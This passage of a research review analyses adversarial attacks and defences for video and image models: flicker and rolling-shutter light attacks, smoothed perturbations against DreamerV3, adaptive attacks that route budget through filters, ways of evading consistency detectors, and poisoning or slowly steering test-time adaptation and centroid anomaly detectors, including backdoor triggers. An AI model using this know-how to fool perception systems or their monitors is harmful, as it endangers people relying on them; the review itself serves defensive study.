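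Researchers disagree about whether inverse dynamics alone can prevent collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses it as the only protection. On DROID, however, Zhang and colleagues found that representations collapsed without SIGReg, whatever weight they gave the action term. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to separate the part of the representation that the actions control from the rest, and reports better robustness than with the standard action loss.

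### Simulated robots with new backgrounds and colours

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, tested same-episode negatives on a larger problem. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, they replaced the distant background with a random photograph that stayed fixed throughout each episode. The arm, the cube and the physics stayed the same, but LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. Their method raised success on the changed task to 78%, and raised it from 14% to 54% on LIBERO-Object, another set of simulated robot tasks.

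The method estimates how each pixel moves between frames and treats negatives differently depending on that motion, so frames with similar motion can keep similar representations. This should reduce the problem of the pendulum that returns to the same state. The comparison with LeWorldModel doesn't separate the effect of the negatives from that of the motion estimates.

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined action prediction with training on slightly noisy frames. With higher colour saturation in a simulated block-pushing task, the model succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for LeWorldModel. It had not trained on saturation changes, so its robustness carried over to a new nuisance. But LeWorldModel had not trained on noisy frames, so action prediction may not explain the whole difference.

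### When slow features help and when fast ones don't

Slow features are sometimes useful for planning. H-JEPA stacks several predictors, each predicting further ahead than the one below. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with a fixed appearance. The robot's legs swing quickly while its position changes slowly, and the higher levels kept the position but lost much of the leg pose. Choosing a route depends on the position, and using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%.

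The higher levels discarded fast detail only where the timescales were well separated. In the three environments where this happened, the fastest part of the scene changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as fast as the slowest. In DROID and two simulated manipulation tasks, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the higher levels kept fast and slow content about equally well. A robot's gripper and the object it carries move together, so their speeds provide little basis for keeping one and discarding the other.

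Rewarding fast change doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the action term with a reward for representations that change between frames. The predictor stopped copying, but the best final score on DROID was only 2.4%. They explain the low score by the share of a feature's motion that is unpredictable, which was 51% in the representation learned with the action term. The share is 50% for noise drawn independently in each frame, because the squared change between frames averages twice the variance, while the best prediction, the mean, has an average squared error equal to the variance. A reward for change therefore barely favors the robot arm over flicker.

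In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, a constantly moving fan is as easy to represent as a wall if it turns predictably, so even "slow" does not quite describe what these models keep. A low-pass filter would blur the fan and a high-pass filter would keep it, but neither selects for relevance to the task. Pong's scoreboard and dust on a lens both change slowly, but only the scoreboard is relevant.

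When the signal and the nuisance change on the same timescale, a model needs another way to tell them apart, such as their shape, a label or the effect of an action. A clip in which the parked van drives off would give the model a way to distinguish it from the dirt on the lens, because the dirt stays where it is.

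## What filters do when the perturbation is deliberate

An engineer can measure how fast a sensor ages and set a filter to match, but an attacker can wait until the filter is set and then choose how fast a perturbation changes. Every filter has to pass the signal, so it also passes a perturbation that changes at the same speed. Defenders reply that a filter still limits the attacker's choices, and that the remaining perturbations may be weaker or easier to notice. The strength of this argument depends on how much the filter blocks and how much damage the perturbations it passes can do.

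### How much of the budget gets through

For the running baseline with a = 0.05, we can calculate the limit exactly. The output of the high-pass filter is a weighted sum of the current reading and all earlier ones:

$$y(t) = (1-a)\,x(t) - a\sum_{k\ge 1}(1-a)^k\,x(t-k)$$

The current reading has a weight of 0.95, the one before it −0.0475, and the weights shrink by 5% per frame from there. Suppose the attacker can change each reading by at most ε. The output changes most when every change has the same sign as its weight, which means +ε now and −ε in all earlier frames. The result is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

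$$(1-a) + a\sum_{k\ge 1}(1-a)^k = 2(1-a) = 1.9$$

An attacker who holds the perturbation at −ε until the baseline settles there, then switches to +ε, therefore produces a perturbation of 1.9ε in the filter's output. With a budget of 8/255, that is about 15/255. Switching after only 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, gives 1.86ε. The output perturbation shrinks as the baseline catches up, but stays above ε for 13 frames. Switching repeatedly every 30 frames gives peaks of 1.56ε, but an average magnitude of only 0.82ε.

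The low-pass filter passes the baseline m(t) itself. Its weights are all positive and add up to 1, so its output cannot exceed ε. The table gives the largest output after the filter has settled, for each of four perturbations.

| Perturbation | High-pass output | Low-pass output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at ε | 0 | 1.00ε |
| Smooth swing between −ε and ε every 60 frames | 0.88ε | 0.44ε |
| Change of sign every frame | 0.97ε | 0.026ε |
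| −ε until the baseline settles, then ε | 1.90ε | 1.00ε |

A slower baseline makes the high-pass filter slightly worse in this respect. At a = 0.005, the limit is 1.99ε.

Low-pass filtering also rules out far more perturbations than subtracting the average over time. I3D, a network that recognises human actions, takes in 90 frames at once, each with 150,528 colour values. Subtracting each value's average over the clip rules out one of 90 independent patterns in time, while keeping only the average rules out 89. But the one remaining pattern still lets the attacker choose 150,528 numbers. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduce ordinary classifiers to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values.

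These limits describe the size of the filter's output, which doesn't by itself determine whether the model errs. A large change in one direction can have almost no effect on a network, while a small change in another has a strong effect. The spike of 1.9ε lasts less than half a second and may have little effect on a network that processes three seconds of video together.

### Flickering light

The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues adds one colour offset to each whole frame. It shows how much a perturbation's pattern matters apart from its size. A flicker computed separately for each clip fooled I3D every time, with an average size of 1% of the brightness range. They then computed a single flicker meant to work on any clip. For comparison, they shuffled its values across frames and colour channels, and also tried random values from the same range. The table gives the percentage of clips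 that I3D misclassified, out of those it had classified correctly before the attack.

| Largest offset allowed (% of brightness range) | Computed flicker | Same values, shuffled | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.2 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 58.4 | 22.9 | 14.2 |
| 15 | 78.1 | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 93.0 | 42.0 | 32.1 |

At every size, the computed order does at least twice as much damage as the shuffled one. But the largest setting allows 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the usual budget for images, and at that size even random flicker causes the network to make mistakes a third of the time.

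An attacker in the room can't know when the network's 90-frame window begins, so Pony and colleagues designed another flicker to work from any starting point. It fooled I3D on 83.1% of clips. They also played such patterns through a coloured smart bulb while someone performed actions in front of a camera. In one example, the network classified ironing as drawing. They give examples of this physical attack but no success rate, and they acknowledge that people can see the flicker when it is designed to work on any scene.

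A temporal low-pass filter would weaken some of these attacks, but an attacker can make the perturbation smoother. Pony and colleagues did this for the juggling clip described earlier by letting the perturbation grow larger. If each version fluctuated randomly at its measured rate, the low-pass filter with a = 0.05 would reduce the smaller version to about 0.3% of the brightness range and the larger, smoother version to about 5%. The filter would also smear the juggling balls.

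A spatial filter works better against this attack. The offset is the same everywhere in a frame, so subtracting each frame's average colour removes it, unless some pixels have reached black or white. A real bulb multiplies the reflected light instead of adding an offset, so the program would have to take logarithms before subtracting. This defence works only while the attacker uses uniform light.

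### A fast light that makes a still pattern

Most cheap cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. If the light flickers much faster than the frame rate, different rows record different brightnesses and the image shows stripes, though people see steady light. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used this effect in *Invisible Perturbations* to make an image classifier give a wrong answer they had chosen.

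Each row records the average of the light over its exposure time. If the light has brightness b(t), and row n starts its exposure at time $s_n$ and stays exposed for a time w, the row records

$$R_n = \frac{1}{w}\int_0^{w} b(s_n+u)\,du$$

The exposure acts as a low-pass filter built into the camera. The phone Sayles and colleagues used reads its 3,024 rows in about 30 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, each row averages the light over the time it takes to read 50 rows, or 1.7% of the image's height. At 1/250 of a second, that time corresponds to 13% of the height, and narrow stripes blur together.

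The measured results agree with this calculation. At exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, the attack produced the chosen answer about 94% of the time. At exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, it stopped working. When the camera's angle and distance varied, the success rate was 84% at 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750. These figures come from few objects, and Sayles and colleagues chose target answers that were easy to reach. In simulation, the success rate ranged from 99% for getting a mug classified as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle classified as binoculars. Bright surroundings also weakened the attack.

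Low-pass filtering defeats the deliberate perturbation here because it averages the flicker before the camera turns it into a pattern. Averaging finished frames in software would be too late. The light may flicker thousands of times a second, but if its stripes fall in the same place in every frame, the perturbation in the video is constant, and a temporal low-pass filter would leave it unchanged. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the attack requires such stable stripes because the car must misread the sign in the same way for enough consecutive frames. A high-pass filter would fade the stripes within about two seconds if the car stood still, but it would fade the sign too.

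The same effect works indoors with everyday lamps. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) uses it against face recognition, either to disturb the image of a face or to stop the system from detecting one.

### Slow perturbations and agents with a memory

A network that retains information from earlier frames already does some smoothing. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and acts on a running summary of its observations. They argue that this summary dilutes perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame, so an attack should push in a consistent direction.

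Their attack adds a changing mixture of 32 fixed patterns to the agent's view. They chose the patterns to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, and they smoothed the mixture over time with a running average. The table shows results on a simulated walking task with a budget of 24/255, three times the usual one. The last column gives the average change in the perturbation between frames.

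| Attack | Reward lost (%) | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen patterns, smoothed | 26.1 | 0.65 |
| 32 chosen patterns, not smoothed | 26.8 | 1.75 |
| One fixed pattern, from an earlier method | 23.3 | 0 |
| Each frame attacked separately, all pixels free | 12.6 | 3.24 |
| 32 random patterns, smoothed | 6.9 | 0.84 |

Smoothing cut the change between frames by almost two thirds but weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. With only five episodes per method, even that small difference may be due to chance. The fixed pattern never changes, yet it did nearly as much damage. The random patterns were smooth and had the same budget but did little harm, which again shows that size and speed don't determine the effect.

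Attacking each frame separately gave a weak result, but that attack also lacked the 32 chosen patterns, so the result doesn't prove that fast perturbations fail. A fixed pattern isn't always enough. In the video game Pong, it lowered the agent's score only from 21 to 18, while the smoothed attack lowered it to 3.

In these experiments the attacker smoothed the perturbations, and the agent had no defensive filter. The results show that an attacker can avoid fast changes with little loss of effectiveness, so the assumption behind a low-pass filter, that attacks change quickly, is weak. A high-pass filter would remove the fixed pattern, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the agent could still walk or play with one.

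Smoothness can also hide tampering with a robot's training data. *SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradual deviations in less than 2% of the data gave a hidden trigger a 93.2% success rate.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Many low-pass defences for still images are based on the belief that adversarial perturbations consist of fine detail. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring how strongly a network's output responds to each spatial frequency in a perturbation. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 responded mostly to high frequencies, while networks trained on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes, responded mostly to low and middle frequencies. The pattern was the same in a different architecture. It also persisted when they shrank the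 ImageNet pictures, so image size doesn't explain it.

The difference probably reflects which frequencies each network uses. Maiya and colleagues trained networks while randomly hiding 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network is open to attack through the features it relies on, whether those are broad shapes or the fine detail that can be enough to classify small pictures.

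They also object to the common inference that an attack is high-frequency if blurring the image defeats it. Removing the low frequencies instead can't settle the question, because it also removes much of what identifies the object. The early successes of blurring came mostly from CIFAR-10, where the attacks fit that description.

Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, offer a better argument for low-pass filtering, one that doesn't require the perturbation to be high-frequency. They found that the energy of adversarial perturbations was spread almost evenly over all spatial frequencies, while the energy of the images was concentrated at the low ones. A filter that keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction therefore keeps most of the image's energy but only a quarter of an evenly spread perturbation's, which halves the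 perturbation's size.

Their result on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with that of Maiya and colleagues, but one team measured the energy in finished perturbations and the other measured the network's response to each frequency. Standard attacks also use only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel up or down by the full step. Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, which may partly explain the even spread.

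Zhang and colleagues entered their filter in a 2019 competition that scored each defense by the average size of the perturbation across images, counting zero for any image the defended network misclassified. The filter alone raised the score from 2.04 to 14.97, adversarial training alone raised it to 9.99, and the two together raised it to 19.05. These results are no reason to prefer the filter to adversarial training, because the competition's attacks were black-box, computed without access to the network's internals. An attacker who knows the filter can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies it keeps, so that the filter removes none of it.

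Later work hasn't settled on one answer. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the findings on high and low frequencies contradictory, and cites research in which attacks on both together did more damage. Overlapping labels add to the confusion. Nie and colleagues found most of the gradient for CLIP at "middle and high" frequencies, while Maiya and colleagues found the response for ImageNet at "low and middle" ones.

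All of these studies concern frequency across an image. For frequency in time, the flicker and DreamerV3 experiments suggest that an attack tends to change quickly by default, because nothing in its calculation links one frame to the next. When the attacker adds a preference for smoothness, the attack changes more slowly and often still works.

### Attacking through the filter

The even split between frequencies disappears once the attacker includes the filter in the calculation. A running average or a blur is a weighted sum, so its gradient is exact and takes little compute. The attacker can use this gradient to concentrate the perturbation budget on changes that pass through the filter.

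Some transformations, such as rounding pixel values or compressing an image as a JPEG, have no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that this rarely protects a model. Because a transformation meant to clean an image returns something close to the original, the attacker can apply it when computing the model's answer but treat it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. If the transformation is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. These methods broke defences that had looked strong, including several based on transforming the input.

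Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but Florian Tramèr and three colleagues showed in 2020 that many of those attacks were too weak. They designed a new attack around each defence's weak point and measured robustness far below what its designers had claimed. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may therefore fail against a better one.

In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) made a broad comparison of simple transformations placed in front of action-recognition networks for video. They attacked the networks on 100 clips with a budget of 8/255. One of the transformations, the temporal median, replaces each pixel's value with the middle value from neighbouring frames, which removes brief changes. The table gives the percentage of clips still classified correctly under two of the seven attacks: a standard gradient attack that takes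 repeated small steps, and a method by Korhonen.

| Defence | Repeated gradient steps | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Temporal median | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Shuffling the frames | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 34.7 |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2 | 56.0 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 58.0 |

The temporal median is the only one of these defences that smooths over time, and under all seven attacks accuracy was slightly lower with it than with no defence. Part of the difference may be accuracy that the filter would lose even without an attack, but the results give no evidence that smoothing protects a video network.

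Spatial changes did much better against Korhonen's attack, but protected few clips from the attack that takes repeated gradient steps. Plinskiy and colleagues included the defence in their attacks only where they could, and their table doesn't mark which results those are. The high figures may therefore come from attacks that didn't take the defence into account.

Removing information can help more when the task doesn't need that information. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, trained two networks to recognise activities such as walking, falling and drinking from radar echoes. They replaced the usual input, which shows how the speeds in the echo change over time, with one that records how strongly each rhythm occurs at each speed but not when it occurs. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack rose from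 0% to 58% in one network and to 27% in the other, with little change in clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training raised both to about 80%, compared with 20% and 40% for adversarial training on the usual input.

This result best supports the view that a transformation can usefully narrow the attacker's choices. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the attack changed the radar signal before the transformation or the transformed input. If it changed the transformed input, the same numerical budget applies to two different quantities, so the comparison doesn't show how much the transformation protects.

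Each filter also has its own gaps. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) studies perturbations that people add to their own videos to keep others from using them in video generators. Here the filter is the attacker's tool, and the perturbation has to survive it. With V for the original video, V′ for the protected one, T for the filter and E for the generator's encoder, the share of the perturbation's effect that survives is

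$$\rho = \frac{\|E(T(V')) - E(T(V))\|^2}{\|E(V') - E(V)\|^2}$$

The filters it tests include averaging each frame with the next, and replacing each frame with the average of the frames before and after it. Suppose for simplicity that E returns the pixels unchanged. If the perturbation changes sign every frame, averaging with the next frame removes it, so ρ = 0, while averaging the two neighbours only flips its sign, so ρ = 1. If the perturbation changes sign every two frames, half the effect remains after averaging with the next frame, while averaging the two neighbours removes it completely. Anyone who knows which filter is in use can therefore choose a pattern that the filter doesn't remove.

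### Comparing each frame with its neighbours

A defender can also leave the video unchanged and raise an alarm when a frame doesn't fit with those around it. *PAT* (2021) combines each frame with the one before and the one after into a "transition frame", which shows only what moves. It trains a detector on transition frames with and without artificial perturbations, so the detector needs no examples of the real attack.

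The simplest comparison of this kind subtracts the average of the two neighbours:

$$d(t) = x(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x(t-1) + x(t+1)\big]$$

The comparison is a high-pass filter, so it finds fast perturbations and misses slow ones. A perturbation in a single frame shows up at its full size, one that changes sign every frame shows up at twice its size, and a constant one cancels completely. The smooth swing with a period of 60 frames shows up at only 0.5% of its size, far less than ordinary movement in the scene.

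*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack that such a detector should find easily. The attacker doesn't know the video network's final task, so the attack tries to confuse the network by rewarding perturbations that make its internal features differ between neighbouring frames. But an attacker who expects a consistency check can reward similarity instead.

The way the attacked system works also favours persistent perturbations. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that a tracking program keeps an object for a set number of frames after the car's detector loses it. An attack that ends sooner doesn't affect the track, so the paper counts only attacks that last longer. Ignoring brief anomalies reduces false alarms, but the remaining attacks are the most likely to look the same from frame to frame.

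*USAD* (2026) instead compares sets of frames. It tests whether 40 frames from an attacked clip differ from 40 clean frames of the same class of action by more than they would if it mixed the frames between the two sets at random. Many small traces of a perturbation can add up to a clear difference, even if no single frame stands out. This test could also reveal a slow perturbation.

However, the test needs a suitable set of clean frames. Frames from one clip share a background and lighting, so two clean clips from different places may also fail it. The video experiment covers only two action classes and uses an existing attack that perturbs few frames, not one designed to evade the detector.

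An informed attacker has to fool the model and evade the detector with the same perturbation. That is harder than fooling the model alone, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods for still images. For video, *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes two detectors based on consistency over time. One, by Jia and colleagues, also rebuilds suspicious frames from clean neighbours, but they tested it only on black-box attacks. Rebuilding can't help if every frame in the clip is perturbed.

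Adding a low-pass filter to a consistency check helps little, because both act on fast perturbations and let slow ones through. Adding a high-pass filter instead covers the fastest and slowest perturbations but misses a wide range in between. The swing with a period of 60 frames, or two seconds, keeps 88% of its size after the high-pass filter and barely registers in the comparison with neighbours. A person crossing a doorway or a van passing a camera also takes about two seconds, so a defender who filters out everything at that speed will lose them as well.

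## Can an attacker steer a system that keeps adapting?

An attacker can steer an adaptive system because it estimates the nuisance from its inputs. Anyone who supplies some of those inputs can change the rule that the system applies to the rest, whereas an attacker facing a fixed filter has to find a perturbation that the filter lets through. In an adaptive classifier that many people share, one user's images can cause errors on another's. In a single camera, a slow change in the light can move the baseline that the system subtracts from every reading.

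### Shifting a batch average

Suppose a shared image classifier re-estimates its normalisation statistics from each batch of 200 images, and an attacker supplies 40 of them. In one channel, the responses to other users' 160 images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the attacker's images all produce a response of 3. The batch mean rises to 0.6 (20% of 3), and the standard deviation rises to 1.5. A response of 1 to another user's unaltered image is then normalised to 0.27 instead of 1.

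Nothing limits how far the attacker can move the mean. If the attacker's images produced a response of 30, they would move it by 6. The median, the value with half the batch below it, is much harder to move. The 100 lowest values in the batch all come from the 160 honest images, so the median lies just above 62.5% of the honest responses. For a bell curve, that is 0.32 standard deviations above the honest mean, whether the attacker's images produce responses of 3 or 30. This limit rises with the attacker's share of the batch, to 0.97 standard deviations if the attacker controls 80 of the 200 images.

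### An attacker who sees the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used projected gradient descent to find images that shift the statistics in a harmful direction. At each step, the attack computes the statistics of the whole batch, uses them to classify one chosen benign image, and changes the attacker's images to push that classification towards a chosen wrong label. It ignores the small weight update that methods such as Tent make, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the system uses. But the attacker must know the network's current weights and see every other image in the batch.

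In the main tests, the attacker could submit any valid image, with no limit on the perturbation. The table shows how often (in per cent) the honest image received the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

| Corrupted images | Attacker's images out of 200 | Statistics re-estimated | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 93.7 | 72.8 |
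| ImageNet | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

An attacker can also raise the error rate across all the benign images in a batch. With 20 malicious images in the batch, the error rate on benign ImageNet images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. Checking submissions by eye would not reliably stop the attack. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 32 malicious images were enough for almost 100% success against a single ImageNet image. In a batch of snowy photographs, an attack using 20 images with specially computed artificial snow succeeded 64% of the time.

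These results describe a worst case, such as an insider who can read the batch before the network processes it. An ordinary user of a shared service sees only their own images and the answers that come back.

### An attacker who sees only their own inputs

Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, tested an attacker who can't control where the poisoned images appear in the stream. The images significantly degraded the adapting networks even when they arrived at random and made up only a small share of the total.

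Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. Their attacker knows the network's original weights but not its current ones, and shares the stream with other users without seeing their images. The attacker trains a copy of the network on the answers the network returns, then uses the copy to compute poisoned images. A penalty keeps the poisoned images' internal features close to those of ordinary images, so that an update that worsens predictions on the poisoned images is likely to worsen predictions on ordinary ones too.

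One version of the attack makes the network uncertain by spreading its prediction evenly over the wrong classes, which causes large updates in methods that minimise entropy. The other version makes the network confident in a wrong class, which defeats methods that skip uncertain images. The table gives error rates in per cent on other users' corrupted CIFAR-10 images. EATA skips uncertain images, and CoTTA is the method with a slowly changing teacher.

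| Method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues, adapted to the new rules | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |

Without access to the other images, the older attack loses most of its effect. The new attacks raise Tent's error rate far above the 43.8% of a network that never adapts. They barely affect CoTTA, so on these images adapting with CoTTA under attack is much better than not adapting. CoTTA did less well on ImageNet, where a standard attack that maximises the network's loss raised its error rate from 63.0% to 68.8%, still well below the 82.1% without adaptation.

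*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that targets only selected images, because an operator might notice one that harms everyone. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patch or a wave pattern, and submits images that teach the network to give a chosen label to any image containing the trigger. The attacker doesn't know the adaptation method or see other users' images, but has to get the trigger into the victim's picture, for example by sticking a patch on an object.

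When the attack used the wave pattern with a budget of 16/255 against Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10, 89.6% of the triggered images received the chosen label, compared with 2.9% without the attack. The mix of labels over all images hardly changed, so counting how often each label occurs would reveal little. Skipping images with uncertain predictions didn't help either, because predictions were more confident on the attacker's images than on ordinary ones.

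### Normalising with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replaced the batch mean with the median. For the responses z in a channel, the new centre η and spread ρ are

$$\eta = \mathrm{med}\{z\}, \qquad \rho^2 = \mathrm{mean}\{(z-\eta)^2\}$$

Replacing the batch mean with the median needs no retraining and works with any method that re-estimates batch statistics. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean arbitrarily far, while the median stays within a finite distance as long as the attacker controls less than half of the values.

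The proof doesn't cover the spread ρ, which is still a mean. If the attacker's images in the earlier example respond at 30, the median moves by only 0.32, but ρ rises to 13.3. Two honest responses that differ by 1 before normalisation differ by less than 0.08 after it. Park and colleagues also tested a version that replaces ρ with the median distance from η, which fixes this weakness. The table compares the three versions without any weight updates. The attacker supplied 40 of every 200 images on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet.

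| Corrupted images | Normalisation | Error without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| | MedBN | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| | Median for centre and spread | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean | 40.1 | 91.8 |
| | MedBN | 40.8 | 2.8 |
| | Median for centre and spread | 46.1 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Mean | 66.6 | 97.8 |
| | MedBN | 69.6 | 0.4 |
| | Median for centre and spread | 85.1 | 0.3 |

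MedBN raises the error slightly on the CIFAR sets and by 3 points on ImageNet. The stricter version raises the ImageNet error to about the level that Su and colleagues measured for the same type of network without adaptation, which cancels the benefit of adapting. Part of this loss may come from scaling. For a bell curve, the median distance from the center is only 0.67 of the standard deviation, and the paper's formula doesn't correct for the difference.

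The reported attack success rates against MedBN probably understate its vulnerability. Park and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence, but the median's gradient is zero for every value in the batch except one, so the attack gets little signal. Their adaptive attack, which keeps the median of the attacker's features close to that of the benign samples, succeeded 7.5% of the time against MedBN with Tent, compared with 18.4% for their standard attack. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, its low success rate is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

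A stronger attacker can compute the perturbation with a smooth substitute for the median, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did for other defences without useful gradients. Nguyen and Nguyen in effect did this by computing their images on the original network, which uses the mean, and then submitting them to a network with MedBN. Their attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. It relies on a trigger, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but the median doesn't stop every attacker who controls a minority of the batch.

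A later defence was also broken in its own designers' tests. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, which processes randomly altered copies of each image. On a collection of artworks, it protected almost as well against AutoAttack as against a simpler gradient attack. Its protection collapsed when the attacker averaged the gradient over the random alterations. The paper therefore limits its claims to attackers who compute their perturbations on a different network.

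### Moving a baseline slowly

An attacker with more time can avoid sudden changes. If the running baseline has a = 0.05 and a lamp brightens the image by 0.001 per frame, on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter's output never exceeds 0.019, but the baseline moves by about 1.0 over 1,000 frames, or 33 seconds of video. An alarm set to go off at 0.05 would catch the same change if it happened at once, but not the ramp. A pixel that started at 0.4 reaches its maximum after 600 frames and can no longer show anything brighter. The attacker can also switch the lamp off once the baseline has moved, which produces the held-then-switched perturbation.

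If the alarm goes off at an output of θ, the fastest ramp that avoids it is

$$r = \frac{a\,\theta}{1-a}$$

per frame. Moving the baseline by a distance D therefore takes D(1−a)/(aθ) frames. For θ = 0.05 and D = 1, that is 380 frames, less than 13 seconds.

Computer security researchers studied this kind of gradual poisoning long before test-time adaptation existed. A simple anomaly detector stores the centre c of the inputs it has seen and flags any new input more than a distance R from it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the update for a detector that remembers the last n points, where a new point x replaces an old point $x_i$:

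$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_i)$$

The attacker submits points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the input they want the detector to eventually accept. Each point passes as normal and pulls the centre a little further toward that input.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph of a detector with unlimited memory. They found that the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the detector's centre, because each new point counts for less as points accumulate. If the detector starts with 1,000 honest points and then receives only the attacker's, moving the centre by three times R takes about 19,000 points. The 2010 paper studies a detector with a limited window, and with a window of 1,000 points the same move takes 3,000. Unlimited memory makes the detector hard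 to steer but also prevents it from following honest drift.

Honest inputs pull the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share p of the points, always at the boundary, and the honest points average zero, the centre settles where

$$c = p\,(c+R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{p}{1-p}\,R$$

An attacker who controls a fifth of the points can move the centre by at most a quarter of R, however long the attack lasts. This limit doesn't apply to the lamp, because it affects every frame and leaves no clean readings to pull the baseline back.

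The closest test on learned perception is *R.I.P.* (2024), which uses repetition instead of a ramp. The attacker finds images that the network misclassifies and keeps submitting them. The network adapts to randomly altered copies of these images, which reinforces its mistakes and can eventually make it collapse. The attacker doesn't need access to the network's weights. According to the paper, an ordinary user could cause the same problem by accident.

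### Limiting what an attacker can move

One remedy is to slow the adaptation. With a = 0.005 instead of 0.05, an attacker who keeps the output below 0.019 needs about 10,500 frames to move the baseline by 1.0. But the filter then leaves about ten times as much natural drift in the output. No value of a can separate the attack from natural drift when the attacker imitates that drift.

Slower adaptation helps against a sudden attack on batch statistics. Park and colleagues tested a running average that starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%. It lowered the targeted attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 18.2%, and adding MedBN lowered it to 8.7%. In the 40-image example, the first batch would move the mean by 0.12 instead of 0.6, but if the attacker repeated the same shift in every batch, the mean would move by a total of 0.54 after ten batches.

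Their tests with an attack on every batch are consistent with such a build-up. The error rate on benign images rose from 21.7% with a single attacked batch to 28.8% with repeated attacks. But it also rose from 31.0% to 35.3% with plain re-estimation, which carries nothing over between batches, so build-up can't explain the whole increase.

Slowly averaging the weights has had similar results. CoTTA, which does this, reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's wave-pattern attack to 13.6%, but the rate rose to 41.4% when they also blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images. They had not optimised the attack against the averaging, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

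Su and colleagues tested several safeguards on a network that minimises entropy. The figures are error rates (%) on corrupted CIFAR-10. Each of the first four rows adds a safeguard to the row above.

| Safeguards | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Skip uncertain images | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Also require consistent answers on altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Also average the weights slowly | 19.8 | 20.2 |
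| Random restoration of weights only | 50.7 | 29.7 |

The combination almost restored the accuracy that Tent had without an attack. Random restoration, a gradual form of reset, helped on its own but added nothing when combined with the other three. Su and colleagues used the same two attacks throughout, so the table doesn't show what an attacker could do by preparing for these safeguards.

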